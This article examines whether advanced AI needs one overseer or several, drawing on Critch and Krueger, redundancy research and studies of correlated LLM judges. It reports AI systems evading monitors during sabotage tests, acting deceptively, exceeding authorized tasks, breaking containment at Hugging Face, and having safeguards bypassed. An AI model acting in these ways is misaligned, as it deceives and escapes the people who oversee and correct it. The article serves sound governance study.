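# One Overseer or Several for Advanced AI: Risk to Human Survival, Security, Legitimacy and Coordination

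## What do one overseer and several overseers mean?

Oversight of advanced AI means monitoring an AI system and its developer, the organisation that trains it, with some power to demand information, set conditions, or block or stop the system. One body, whether a company, a government or an international authority, can hold all of this power, or several bodies can share it and check one another. The choice matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, because developers now rate some of these systems as dangerous and some researchers think later ones could cause human extinction.

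The decision by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to release its new model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows what there is to oversee. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It released Astra two days later and planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without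 the company's monitors noticing.

Many people could have a say in a release like this one. OpenAI's managers and safety staff make the first assessment. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business, is above them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set terms for that structure in 2025. Two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, examine OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements. The US government can restrict access to a model by order, as it did to a rival's models in June 2026. The owners of software in which Astra might find a flaw are stakeholders, people whose interests the system affects, but they are not overseers because nobody has given them any power over it.

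### The powers of an overseer

These bodies differ in what they are allowed to do. Some can only receive documents, test results or access to the model. Others can also advise the developer on what they find, but the developer makes the decision. The American and British institutes work with OpenAI in this way. For example, they have tried to break its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI says the collaboration has improved its security.

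An overseer that sets conditions can delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, told Fortune (2025) that it can request delays "until certain mitigations are met". The committee can also halt a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI calls this power "an effective approval right".

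Stopping a system means withdrawing one that people already use. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. The government used export-control powers, so an overseer's strongest power may come from a law written without AI safety in mind.

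An overseer's actual power can be greater or less than its formal power. Kolter has testified in court that his committee twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data delayed other models as well, so the power to see information can work as a mild power to block. The power to block also depends on the power to see, since an overseer cannot block a danger it has not heard about. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the public does not know whether the committee heard of earlier containment failures before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

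### Developers, overseers and interests

People arguing about "one or several" often confuse three numbers: how many developers build frontier AI, how many overseers watch them, and how many interests a single overseer represents. Each can change while the others stay fixed. For example, ten developers could answer to one agency or to several. Showing that a race between developers is dangerous is therefore not enough to show that a single agency should inspect them.

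The number of interests represented is the hardest thing to determine from an organisation chart. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity, so one overseer making a single judgement acts for all of them. An international agency whose board includes twenty states with different politics is also one overseer in law, with one mandate and one final decision. But in its voting it acts as several, because the members can disagree and may be able to block one another.

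Counting legal bodies can also overstate how many independent judgements a risky decision has to pass. OpenAI's nonprofit and its business have legally separate boards, but Not For Private Gain found that every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the business's board.

### Four basic arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one body decides alone. OpenAI did so in late September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Four weeks earlier, the company had judged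 Astra itself safe enough to release. In both cases the public depended on a developer's reading of its own tests.

Several bodies can instead examine the same thing. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of uses. Days after the launch, the US government, the only one of these testers that could switch the model off, suspended access anyway. It gave no details in its letter, though Anthropic understood that officials had learned of some way around the safeguards.

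When overseers have different tasks, each covers part of the problem. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. The nonprofit's committee reviews the process and can demand more. The attorneys general watch whether the nonprofit keeps control of the business. This division saves effort and lets each body know its subject well. But if the advisory group misjudges a model, an attorney general studying board appointments will probably not notice.

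A committee that votes combines several judgements into one decision. Suppose five states run an agency that licenses AI models for release. Under majority rule, three states can approve a model over the objections of the other two. Under unanimity, each state has a veto. The committee can use a different rule for shutting down a system than for approving one. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that each member of a diverse committee could have the authority to begin a shutdown alone.

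Legally separate overseers can still work closely together, and two agencies that share all their information and assumptions may act almost as a single overseer. Critch and Krueger define collaboration in oversight as the exchange of reliable information and commitments. Collaboration lets institutions pool what they know, but Critch and Krueger warn that it can also expose each institution to the others' failures, entangle their operations, encourage collusion against the public, or produce groupthink, in which members shift their beliefs towards the group's consensus.

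### Who delegates to whom

Critch and Krueger classify cases by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems they use, in that order. They call it delegation when people hand a system a task they want done.

| Type of delegation | Who hands work to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One stakeholder to one system | A company has one model answer its letters |
| Single/multi | One stakeholder to several systems | A company runs a hundred models that divide up its work |
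| Multi/single | Several stakeholders to one system | Three states share a model that monitors a river |
| Multi/multi | Several stakeholders to several systems | Rival banks trade through rival models |

A single stakeholder can be a whole institution, if its members are organised and agree enough for it to act like one person. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* treats when an institution meets that standard as an open research question. Real cases tend towards the bottom row of the table. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch imagines Microsoft paying OpenAI to summarise its customers' emails so that Microsoft's programmers know what to fix. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summaries and Microsoft for the repairs, but nobody is responsible for the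 whole process.

On this account, delegation succeeds when people can understand what the system will do, convey what they want from it, and take back control when understanding and communication fail. Each of these abilities is harder to define for a group. Critch asks whether a team understands a system once every member does, or only once the members can also hold a productive meeting about it. Any committee of overseers that has to read a safety report and act on it faces the same difficulty.

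The scheme does not count overseers. A company that runs one model for its own purposes is a single/single case even if four agencies inspect it, and three states that share a model could leave all inspection to one office.

### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger doubt that one stakeholder would keep sole control of a powerful AI system for long. Their multiplicity thesis holds that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one such system, others will probably have incentives to acquire a share of control or to copy what the system can do. They describe four ways sole control could end: outsiders may want a share because the system matters so much; the creators may fall out over how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question; the owners may sell copies; or rival research groups may see what is possible and build their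 own.

Events in 2026 fit parts of this. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's 'most powerful' AI model suspended days after debut* reports that Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Pentagon over the government's use of its AI tools, which is a plain example of the first route. When the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic also argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws, which suggests some spread of ability between developers. However, neither case involved a system that could dominate the world, and the thesis is only about incentives, which a government with enough force might frustrate. Some people draw the opposite lesson from the thesis and want the first powerful system to prevent all others. Critch grants that their reasoning is logically valid but calls the plan "crazy" politically and socially, because it would alienate everyone whose cooperation it needs.

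If control does spread, institutions will have to cope with many stakeholders and many systems at once. Critch and Krueger set out three views of whether they would manage without technical preparation:

- On the optimistic view, people could coordinate by ordinary political means when the time came. The Montreal Protocol banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm, and a loose community of engineers has long run the internet's protocols by "rough consensus".
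- On the pessimistic view, the tools would outrun the people. Competing firms' trading algorithms produced the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and in the First World War generals met machine guns and mustard gas with tactics from an earlier age.
- The precautionary view makes no forecast. It holds that working out the problems of many stakeholders and many systems in advance is wise either way, and that the best use of pessimism is to prevent what it predicts.

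The precautionary view is the easiest to defend because it doesn't depend on confidence about the future, but it leaves open how much preparation is enough. The optimists' best example also depended on having time, since fourteen years passed between the discovery and the treaty. By contrast, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI first said in August 2026 that Astra might reach its Critical level. It released the model on 3 September. The comparison is loose, because a product launch is a much smaller undertaking than a treaty. Critch adds a reason to expect little warning. Once a developer can make a system do what one customer wants, the developer can sell it, and the many-stakeholder problem begins when it does.

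### Why extinction changes the question

People survived the ozone scare, the flash crash and the First World War, and could change their rules afterwards. Existential safety, which means protection against human extinction, allows no such second attempt. Critch and Krueger explain this with their term "prepotent AI", meaning technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and that people could not stop or reverse even if everyone agreed to try. Humans need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, while machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars, so most large changes to the planet would kill us. Critch and Krueger conclude that people would probably not survive a prepotent system that nobody had worked to make safe. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build one, and in 2020 they held that existing AI posed no risk on this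 scale.

If they are right, the power to stop a system lasts only for a limited time. A model might also become prepotent only after its release, so an overseer who approves it expecting someone to monitor it could find that it is too late to intervene.

One permissive decision can then harm everyone, including people whose own overseers were careful. Suppose that five countries each have one developer of such a system and their own overseer, and that each overseer has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly approving a fatal release. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one overseer makes one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Although this example has five overseers, each release needs approval from only one. A very different arrangement would require all five to approve the same release, and they might refuse risks that a single body would take for its own purposes.

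Critch worries that concentrating power creates "one point of failure", and that spreading it thinly can leave a danger that nobody is responsible for preventing. He thinks the most likely catastrophes are of the second kind. He and Krueger give an example with two developers. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects online and lacks one ability that would make it unstoppable. Group B publishes an algorithm for anyone to use freely, and Group A's system learns the missing ability from it. If each group had its own overseer who examined only that group, both overseers could have approved the work in good faith.

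## Why might one overseer accept a risk that several would refuse?

An overseer might accept some danger to everyone to get something else it wants from a release. A government may want a military advantage, a company may want revenue, and a health ministry may want new medicines. Critch and Krueger use this idea to argue for shared oversight. They imagine two groups, such as states or companies, with different beliefs and values, one of which would accept some risk of human extinction to advance a political agenda it thinks important. If that group governs an AI system alone, it weighs its agenda against only its own survival. If both groups govern the system, their decision has to account for the survival of both, since extinction would kill both, but only one of them supports the agenda.

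They call this behaviour idiosyncratic risk-taking, and they want to reduce it while still letting the groups take "broadly agreeable risks". In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch describes a committee deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system. One member would accept a danger to society for the sake of anti-ageing research. Another doesn't care about ageing but would accept the danger for space travel. The members cannot agree on which risk is worth taking, so they take neither and wait until they can proceed more safely. Their private ambitions roughly cancel out, but their wish to avoid extinction does not, because they all share it. Critch accepts that this slows progress and thinks the delay may make humanity safer.

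The argument is part of a wider objective that Critch and Krueger call facilitating collaborative governance, which means helping governments, companies and other groups govern AI together by law. They give three reasons why institutions might want this: to represent different views fairly, to pool what they know, and to give more weight to goals that everyone shares. Pooling knowledge helps against accidental risks, and giving weight to shared goals helps against deliberate ones. Better testing cannot prevent deliberate risks, because an overseer can understand a danger and still accept it.

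### A model with two overseers

Suppose releasing a system brings an overseer a private gain *g* but has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in which each party loses *C*. The overseer approves the release only if *g* is greater than its expected loss, *pC*. With invented values of *p* = 5% and *C* = 100, each party's expected loss is 5.

| Private gains | A decides alone | B decides alone | Both must approve |
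|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 8, B gains 3 | Approves | Refuses | Refused |
| A gains 3, B gains 8 | Refuses | Approves | Refused |
| A gains 6, B gains 6 | Approves | Approves | Approved |

When A gains 8 and B gains 3, A expects to end up 3 ahead and B expects to end up 2 behind. B would refuse as the only overseer, so adding a second overseer makes a difference only when the first is too eager. People designing an institution seldom know in advance which overseer will be too eager, and requiring both to approve protects them either way.

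When both overseers gain 6, both approve and the release goes ahead, even though its chance of catastrophe is 5%, the same as for the releases they refused. Requiring joint approval therefore stops risks that benefit only some of the overseers, but it can allow an equally dangerous release that benefits them all.

The argument fails for overseers who share an agenda. Suppose each overseer has an even chance of gaining more than 5 from any new proposal. A single overseer then approves half of the proposals. If the gains are independent, two overseers both approve a quarter of them, and three all approve an eighth. But two ministries that want the same military lead will tend to gain from the same releases. If their gains always rise and fall together, they both approve the same half, and adding more ministries whose gains move with theirs doesn't reduce that share.

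A developer that oversees itself is likely to be in A's position, because it profits from the release. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch compares AI companies with pharmaceutical companies that handle dangerous viruses. These drug companies need certification, follow standard safety protocols and undergo third-party audits. Nobody would accept a drug company's promise to write its own rules for handling a virus in private, and Critch argues that society should eventually stop accepting such promises from technology companies too.

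### Buying consent

The first refusal in the table depends on A and B not making a deal. If A pays B 2.5, each gains 5.5, which is more than the expected loss of 5, so both approve. Any payment between 2 and 3 would work. A could instead offer B cheap access to the model or support in an unrelated dispute, but none of these deals would make the system safer.

A deal is possible whenever the overseers' combined gain is greater than their combined expected loss, which here is 11 against 10. Suppose instead that A gains 8 and B gains nothing. B would want more than 5 to agree, and A could offer less than 3, so the release would fail even if they bargained freely. This case best fits Critch and Krueger's reasoning, because only one group has the agenda. Each additional overseer who gains nothing raises the compensation A must offer by 5, so with four such overseers beside it, A would need a gain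 of more than 25. Adding overseers therefore makes a private agenda harder to push through, but a large enough gain could still let A compensate them all.

Overseers can also trade votes without paying each other. In Critch's committee, suppose the anti-ageing project is worth 8 to its supporter and 3 to the other member, and the space project is worth 3 and 8 to them respectively. Each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each member would lose 100. The committee would refuse either project by itself, because one member would gain only 3 and expect to lose 5. But if the members vote on the two together, each gains 11. The chance that at least one project causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so each expects to lose 9.75, and both approve. The committee has then accepted almost twice the risk that either member would have taken alone.

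Critch and Krueger propose a better trade, in which each side accepts a new restraint. In their example, the Alpha Institute worries about how the Beta Institute will use a new AI technology. Alpha could give Beta some control over Alpha's use of it in exchange for similar control over Beta's. The vote-traders in the committee, by contrast, each gave up an objection. Both deals look like cooperation, so an outsider might struggle to tell which one is collusion. Critch and Krueger note that companies sharing control of AI would have to do so without breaking antitrust law, which exists to prevent collusion.

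### Who has to be included

The bargain between A and B looks worse once the model includes other people. Suppose three more parties gain nothing from the release, have no say in it, and each face an expected loss of 5. The total expected loss is now 25, against a total gain of 11. A and B are each 0.5 ahead after their deal, while the three outsiders have a combined expected loss of 15.

If the outsiders could also refuse, no payment would win them over, because they would want more than 15 in total and A and B have only 1 to spare. In this model, people's protection depends less on the number of overseers than on whether somebody with the power to refuse counts their losses. One overseer with a duty to weigh all five parties' losses would refuse a release that two self-interested overseers would approve. The attorney general of Delaware has a duty somewhat like this towards the beneficiaries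 of OpenAI's nonprofit, though having a duty doesn't guarantee that an official will act on it.

*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, of imposing serious risk on the rest of humanity without its consent. When the risk is extinction, nearly everyone alive is left out of the decision. They cannot all sit on a committee, so they need representatives, and bribing a representative can cost less than compensating the people she represents. Suppose a delegate speaks for a million people who each expect to lose 5. Compensating them would cost A at least 5 million, but a corrupt delegate who cares only about her own expected loss of 5 might agree for 6.

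On the Alignment Forum, a commenter on Critch's 2020 essay made a related objection. The commenter agreed that letting more people make demands of AI companies probably improves safety, because most people value survival and outsiders may be less biased about how dangerous a company's technology is. But the commenter thought that the structure of governance matters more than how many people take part. Regulators captured by an industry, for example, tend to be lenient towards established companies and strict with newcomers. Critch replied by defending the European Union's data protection law, which he had praised in the essay. He valued it, despite its flaws, because with it governments began to decide what technology companies may design their systems to do. He agreed with the commenter that researchers should support only legitimate demands. In the model, A and B are two overseers and still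 approve a release that leaves the five parties worse off as a whole, which supports the commenter's point about structure.

### Overseers who doubt the danger or ignore the future

So far A and B have agreed that the risk is 5%, but in practice each overseer acts on its own estimate. B, who gains 3, will approve if it thinks the risk is below 3%. If B believes the risk is 2% when it is really 5%, both overseers approve without any payment. The second overseer therefore prevents the release only if it has little to gain and does not greatly underestimate the risk.

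Critch and Krueger suggest a service to help overseers settle such disagreements. It could detect that a conflict of interest was affecting someone's assessment of a risk, then ask that person to reconsider or recommend that they withdraw from the decision. In the model, if A withdrew, B would remain and refuse the risk. But A could also demand that B withdraw, perhaps because B has invested in a rival developer. If B did, A would approve the risk alone. A committee using this remedy would need to prevent a withdrawal from removing its only objection.

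Some mathematics supports the hope that discussion can settle these disagreements. Critch and Krueger cite Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which shows that if two ideally rational people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Scott Aaronson later described a way for such people to come within a margin ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information. For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 10,000 bits, or less than a page of plain text, so they would not need to talk much. But overseers are not ideally rational, and those with different politics and training may not start with the same probabilities.

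Critch and Krueger also consider plans that people can agree on without settling the facts. Such plans can keep a committee working, but Critch and Krueger warn that people might then lose the incentive to find out what is true. Buying consent creates the same problem, because A and B can make their deal without either persuading the other, even if A thinks the risk is 1% and B thinks it is 5%.

An overseer can also believe the danger is real but give too little weight to the loss. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* quotes a 2007 article by Jason Matheny, who observed that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration and that risk assessments rarely value future generations. Suppose 40 of the 100 units in *C* are losses to people alive now and 60 are losses to people who would have lived later. If B ignores the later people, it expects to lose only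 2, so it approves for its gain of 3.

Adding the three outsiders no longer solves the problem if they ignore the future too. The five parties together now expect to lose 10, while A and B gain 11, so A and B can buy everyone's consent. Future people cannot negotiate or receive a payment, so they are protected only if some overseer has a duty to count their losses and takes that duty seriously.

### When refusing is dangerous

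In the model so far, refusal also carries no risk. But the system might defend people against some other threat, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Releasing it would then cut each party's expected loss from 10 to 5, so even a party with no private gain should approve.

Several overseers could still fail to approve the release. They might disagree about the outside threat, or one of them might use its power to refuse to bargain for something else. B is better off with the release, but it can threaten to block it unless A gives B something in return. Critch and Krueger see a similar danger in letting overseers shut down a system that society depends on, because a malicious actor could abuse the threat of a shutdown. They would give this power only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make it revocable.

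Critch and Krueger apply the worry to what they call existential safety systems, which are organisations, automated tools or combinations of both whose main purpose is to protect the whole world. One might warn governments that a group is becoming able to build a destructive technology, and another might issue shutdown commands to dangerous AI. Many countries would want a part in governing such a system because it could easily be misused. If they could not agree on who controlled it, perhaps nobody would build it. People would then have to live with the danger or give up valuable activities that are too risky without the protection. Critch nevertheless told the Future of Life Institute that anyone planning a large intervention for safety would need many people's agreement to be allowed to do it. He said he did not know how much risk people should accept to save the world.

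Critch later returned to the plan of using the first very powerful AI to stop all the other projects, which its supporters called a "pivotal act". *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) criticises the plan, and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes an alternative in which several companies and states would each carry out part of the change. Critch's example is a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Different institutions would design the devices, build them and install them in different countries.

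Critch thinks this would be safer because the world would change piece by piece. He also thinks a laboratory planning to destroy everyone else's AI chips would frighten its rivals into trying to act first. He admits that coordinating many institutions takes more effort and does not predict that they would succeed.

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs" (the chips that run AI), replied in the comments that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. His objection to Critch's example is fair, because someone would have to control a network that could disable computers everywhere. But it doesn't refute the more modest claim that several overseers would refuse some risks that one would take.

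Another commenter on Critch's post pointed out that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause harm or less likely to be followed by harm. The commenter gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration blocking some Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic. In the commenter's view, this prevented harm from the tests themselves, but the lack of testing did much more harm. The commenter expected careful AI projects to be slower than careless ones, and feared that extra hurdles would make the careful projects finish too late or cut corners on safety.

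Whether this fear is justified depends on what other developers would do after a refusal. A joint refusal gives people time to make the system safer if the overseers can hold back every developer that could build it. If they can hold back only the most careful developer, a less careful one may release something similar a few months later.

### The costs of working together

Well-meaning overseers can still have the shared failures and entangled operations that Critch and Krueger warn about. If B closes its own laboratory and relies on A's tests, a mistake by A can lead both to approve a dangerous system. A might also switch off a shared database during an emergency without knowing that B needs it to monitor a different model. Critch and Krueger do not estimate how often either problem would occur, and they leave open when collaborative governance works better than independent governance.

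Their warning that adding groups can diffuse responsibility for a shared danger is the hardest to reconcile with their own argument. A member who wants anti-ageing research will speak up for it, because nobody else on the committee is likely to. But every member wants to avoid extinction, so each may assume that another has checked the danger. If they all do, nobody may argue for survival at the meeting.

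## Do more overseers catch more mistakes?

With several overseers, one may notice a danger that another has missed. The political scientist Martin Landau made this case for government offices in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with an airline flight that had a rudder problem but landed safely because the pilot used other features of the aircraft. Landau credited the reliability of airliners to this redundancy, which means having more parts than the job strictly needs, and he thought organisations needed it too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" in an organisation, "error could not be detected". Two offices doing the same work can compare answers, and if the answers differ, at least one must be wrong,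 so people know to look again.

Suppose each overseer catches a given flaw with probability 0.7. If three overseers work independently, so that one missing the flaw doesn't make another more likely to miss it, they all miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.027 = 0.973.

### Shared blind spots

Now suppose all three overseers use the same test, and 20% of flaws never show up in it. Each overseer still catches 70% of all flaws, so each must catch 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%, of the visible ones. All three miss a visible flaw with probability 0.125³, or about 0.002. Together they catch 0.8 × 0.998, or about 80% of all flaws, compared with 97.3% for independent overseers. Adding more overseers who use the same test cannot raise the total above 80%.

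Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) reported that people generally had difficulty judging how much these failures reduce the reliability of redundant safety systems. Such failures also occur in airliners, Landau's example. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes a DC-10 whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage. When an accident destroyed that part, the crew lost all the hydraulics at once.

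In the example above, a fourth overseer who is equally good and uses the same test raises the share of flaws caught only from 79.8% to 79.98%. A fourth who catches only 40% of flaws, but by an unrelated method that works equally well on all of them, raises it to about 88%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly recommends that, among techniques for making AI safe, researchers often favour one that fails for different reasons from the others, even if it fails more often.

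### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, different people write separate versions of a program, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. The method should be very reliable if programmers who work separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

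Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that researchers had already tested several million times.

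Six programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number expected if failures were independent (about 126, as implied by their test statistic). Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. One Irvine program failed on 97 inputs, and a particular Virginia program also failed on 94 of these, when less than one such coincidence would be expected by chance.

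About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. If so, a danger that one overseer finds hard to see may be hard for the others too, even if they never meet.

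Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of the method, and several of his former students objected. They said Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process and a small problem, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

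Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and fixed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ. They reported that a NASA group repeated the analysis on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Knight and Leveson knew of no experiment showing that a better process would produce fewer shared failures, though their critics may be right that it would.

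Shared mistakes took away much of the expected benefit of redundancy, but extra versions still helped. The average program in the 1986 experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, while voting groups of three failed on about 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been closer to 0.00015%. In an earlier UCLA experiment with much worse programs, and possibly harder inputs, voting only cut the failure rate from 27% to 20%.

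### When extra guards make people careless

People, unlike programs, may work differently when they know that others are checking too. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work on duplicate agencies for overlooking this. If one diligent overseer catches 70% of flaws, but three who rely on each other catch only 30% each, the three together catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In this example, three overseers do better than one only if each catches more than about 33%.

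After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, because any new guard might secretly work for the attackers, and one insider could defeat the whole force. The second is shirking, as in the calculation above. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel protected take greater risks. Norman compares it to drivers who go faster once they have seat belts.

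Overcompensation is most dangerous when the protection is weaker than people think. In the earlier example, one overseer lets 30% of flaws through, and three who share a blind spot let 20% through. If developers trust the three and submit 50% more flawed systems, as many flaws get through as with one overseer. If the three were independent, developers would have to submit about eleven times as many flawed systems to cancel out the benefit.

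The political scientist Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on how much people shirk. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with cases in which each additional guard reduces everybody's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table shows how effective the whole force would be in each case.

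| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn had no public data to show which column is closest to the truth, but he found the first implausible because experienced people protect many sites with large guard forces. He added that extra colleagues can make people try harder. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people for any critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to do harm.

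*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Insiders made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and worsened the insider problem. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security. But the simulation shows only what its assumptions imply, and one of them was that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number rose. An institution that hired more supervisors along with the guards might avoid the problem.

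### Shared responsibility and groupthink

Psychologists call this kind of shirking diffusion of responsibility, which Critch and Krueger warn about. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, each participant heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the victim was cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

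Each person was less likely to report the seizure in larger groups, but a victim needs only one person to act. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. For two people at 62% each, it is about 86%. On this rough calculation, the extra bystanders made almost no difference to the victim's chance of getting help.

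A 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In a 2020 study of security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries, Richard Philpot and colleagues found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and that someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. But an overseer reading a safety report, unlike a bystander at a street fight, first has to work out that something is wrong. Ghaffarzadegan points out that in ambiguous situations people may conclude that all is well because nobody else seems worried.

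NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and Norman suspects that they missed the error partly because there were so many of them. But if they all relied on the same drawings, a shared blind spot would explain why they missed it just as well.

Groupthink can also make overseers miss a danger together. Irving Janis, who developed the idea in 1972 from policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, thought close-knit groups were especially prone to it. Experiments have supported only parts of his theory. In a 1977 study by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders pushed their own view early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, but how close-knit the group was made no clear difference. This suggests that a forceful chair is a bigger risk to a committee of overseers than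 friendship between members. Each member could write down their findings before hearing anyone else's.

### When overseers rely on the same AI

An overseer with too many test results to read can use a language model to judge them. If several overseers do this, their independence depends partly on whether their models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to overrate weaker models, because it marked a wrong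 answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a related bias when they had nine models judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Alibaba model rated a smaller model from its own family above a more accurate one from Meta. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. An overseer who uses the most capable model available may therefore be more accurate but also more likely to miss what other overseers miss.

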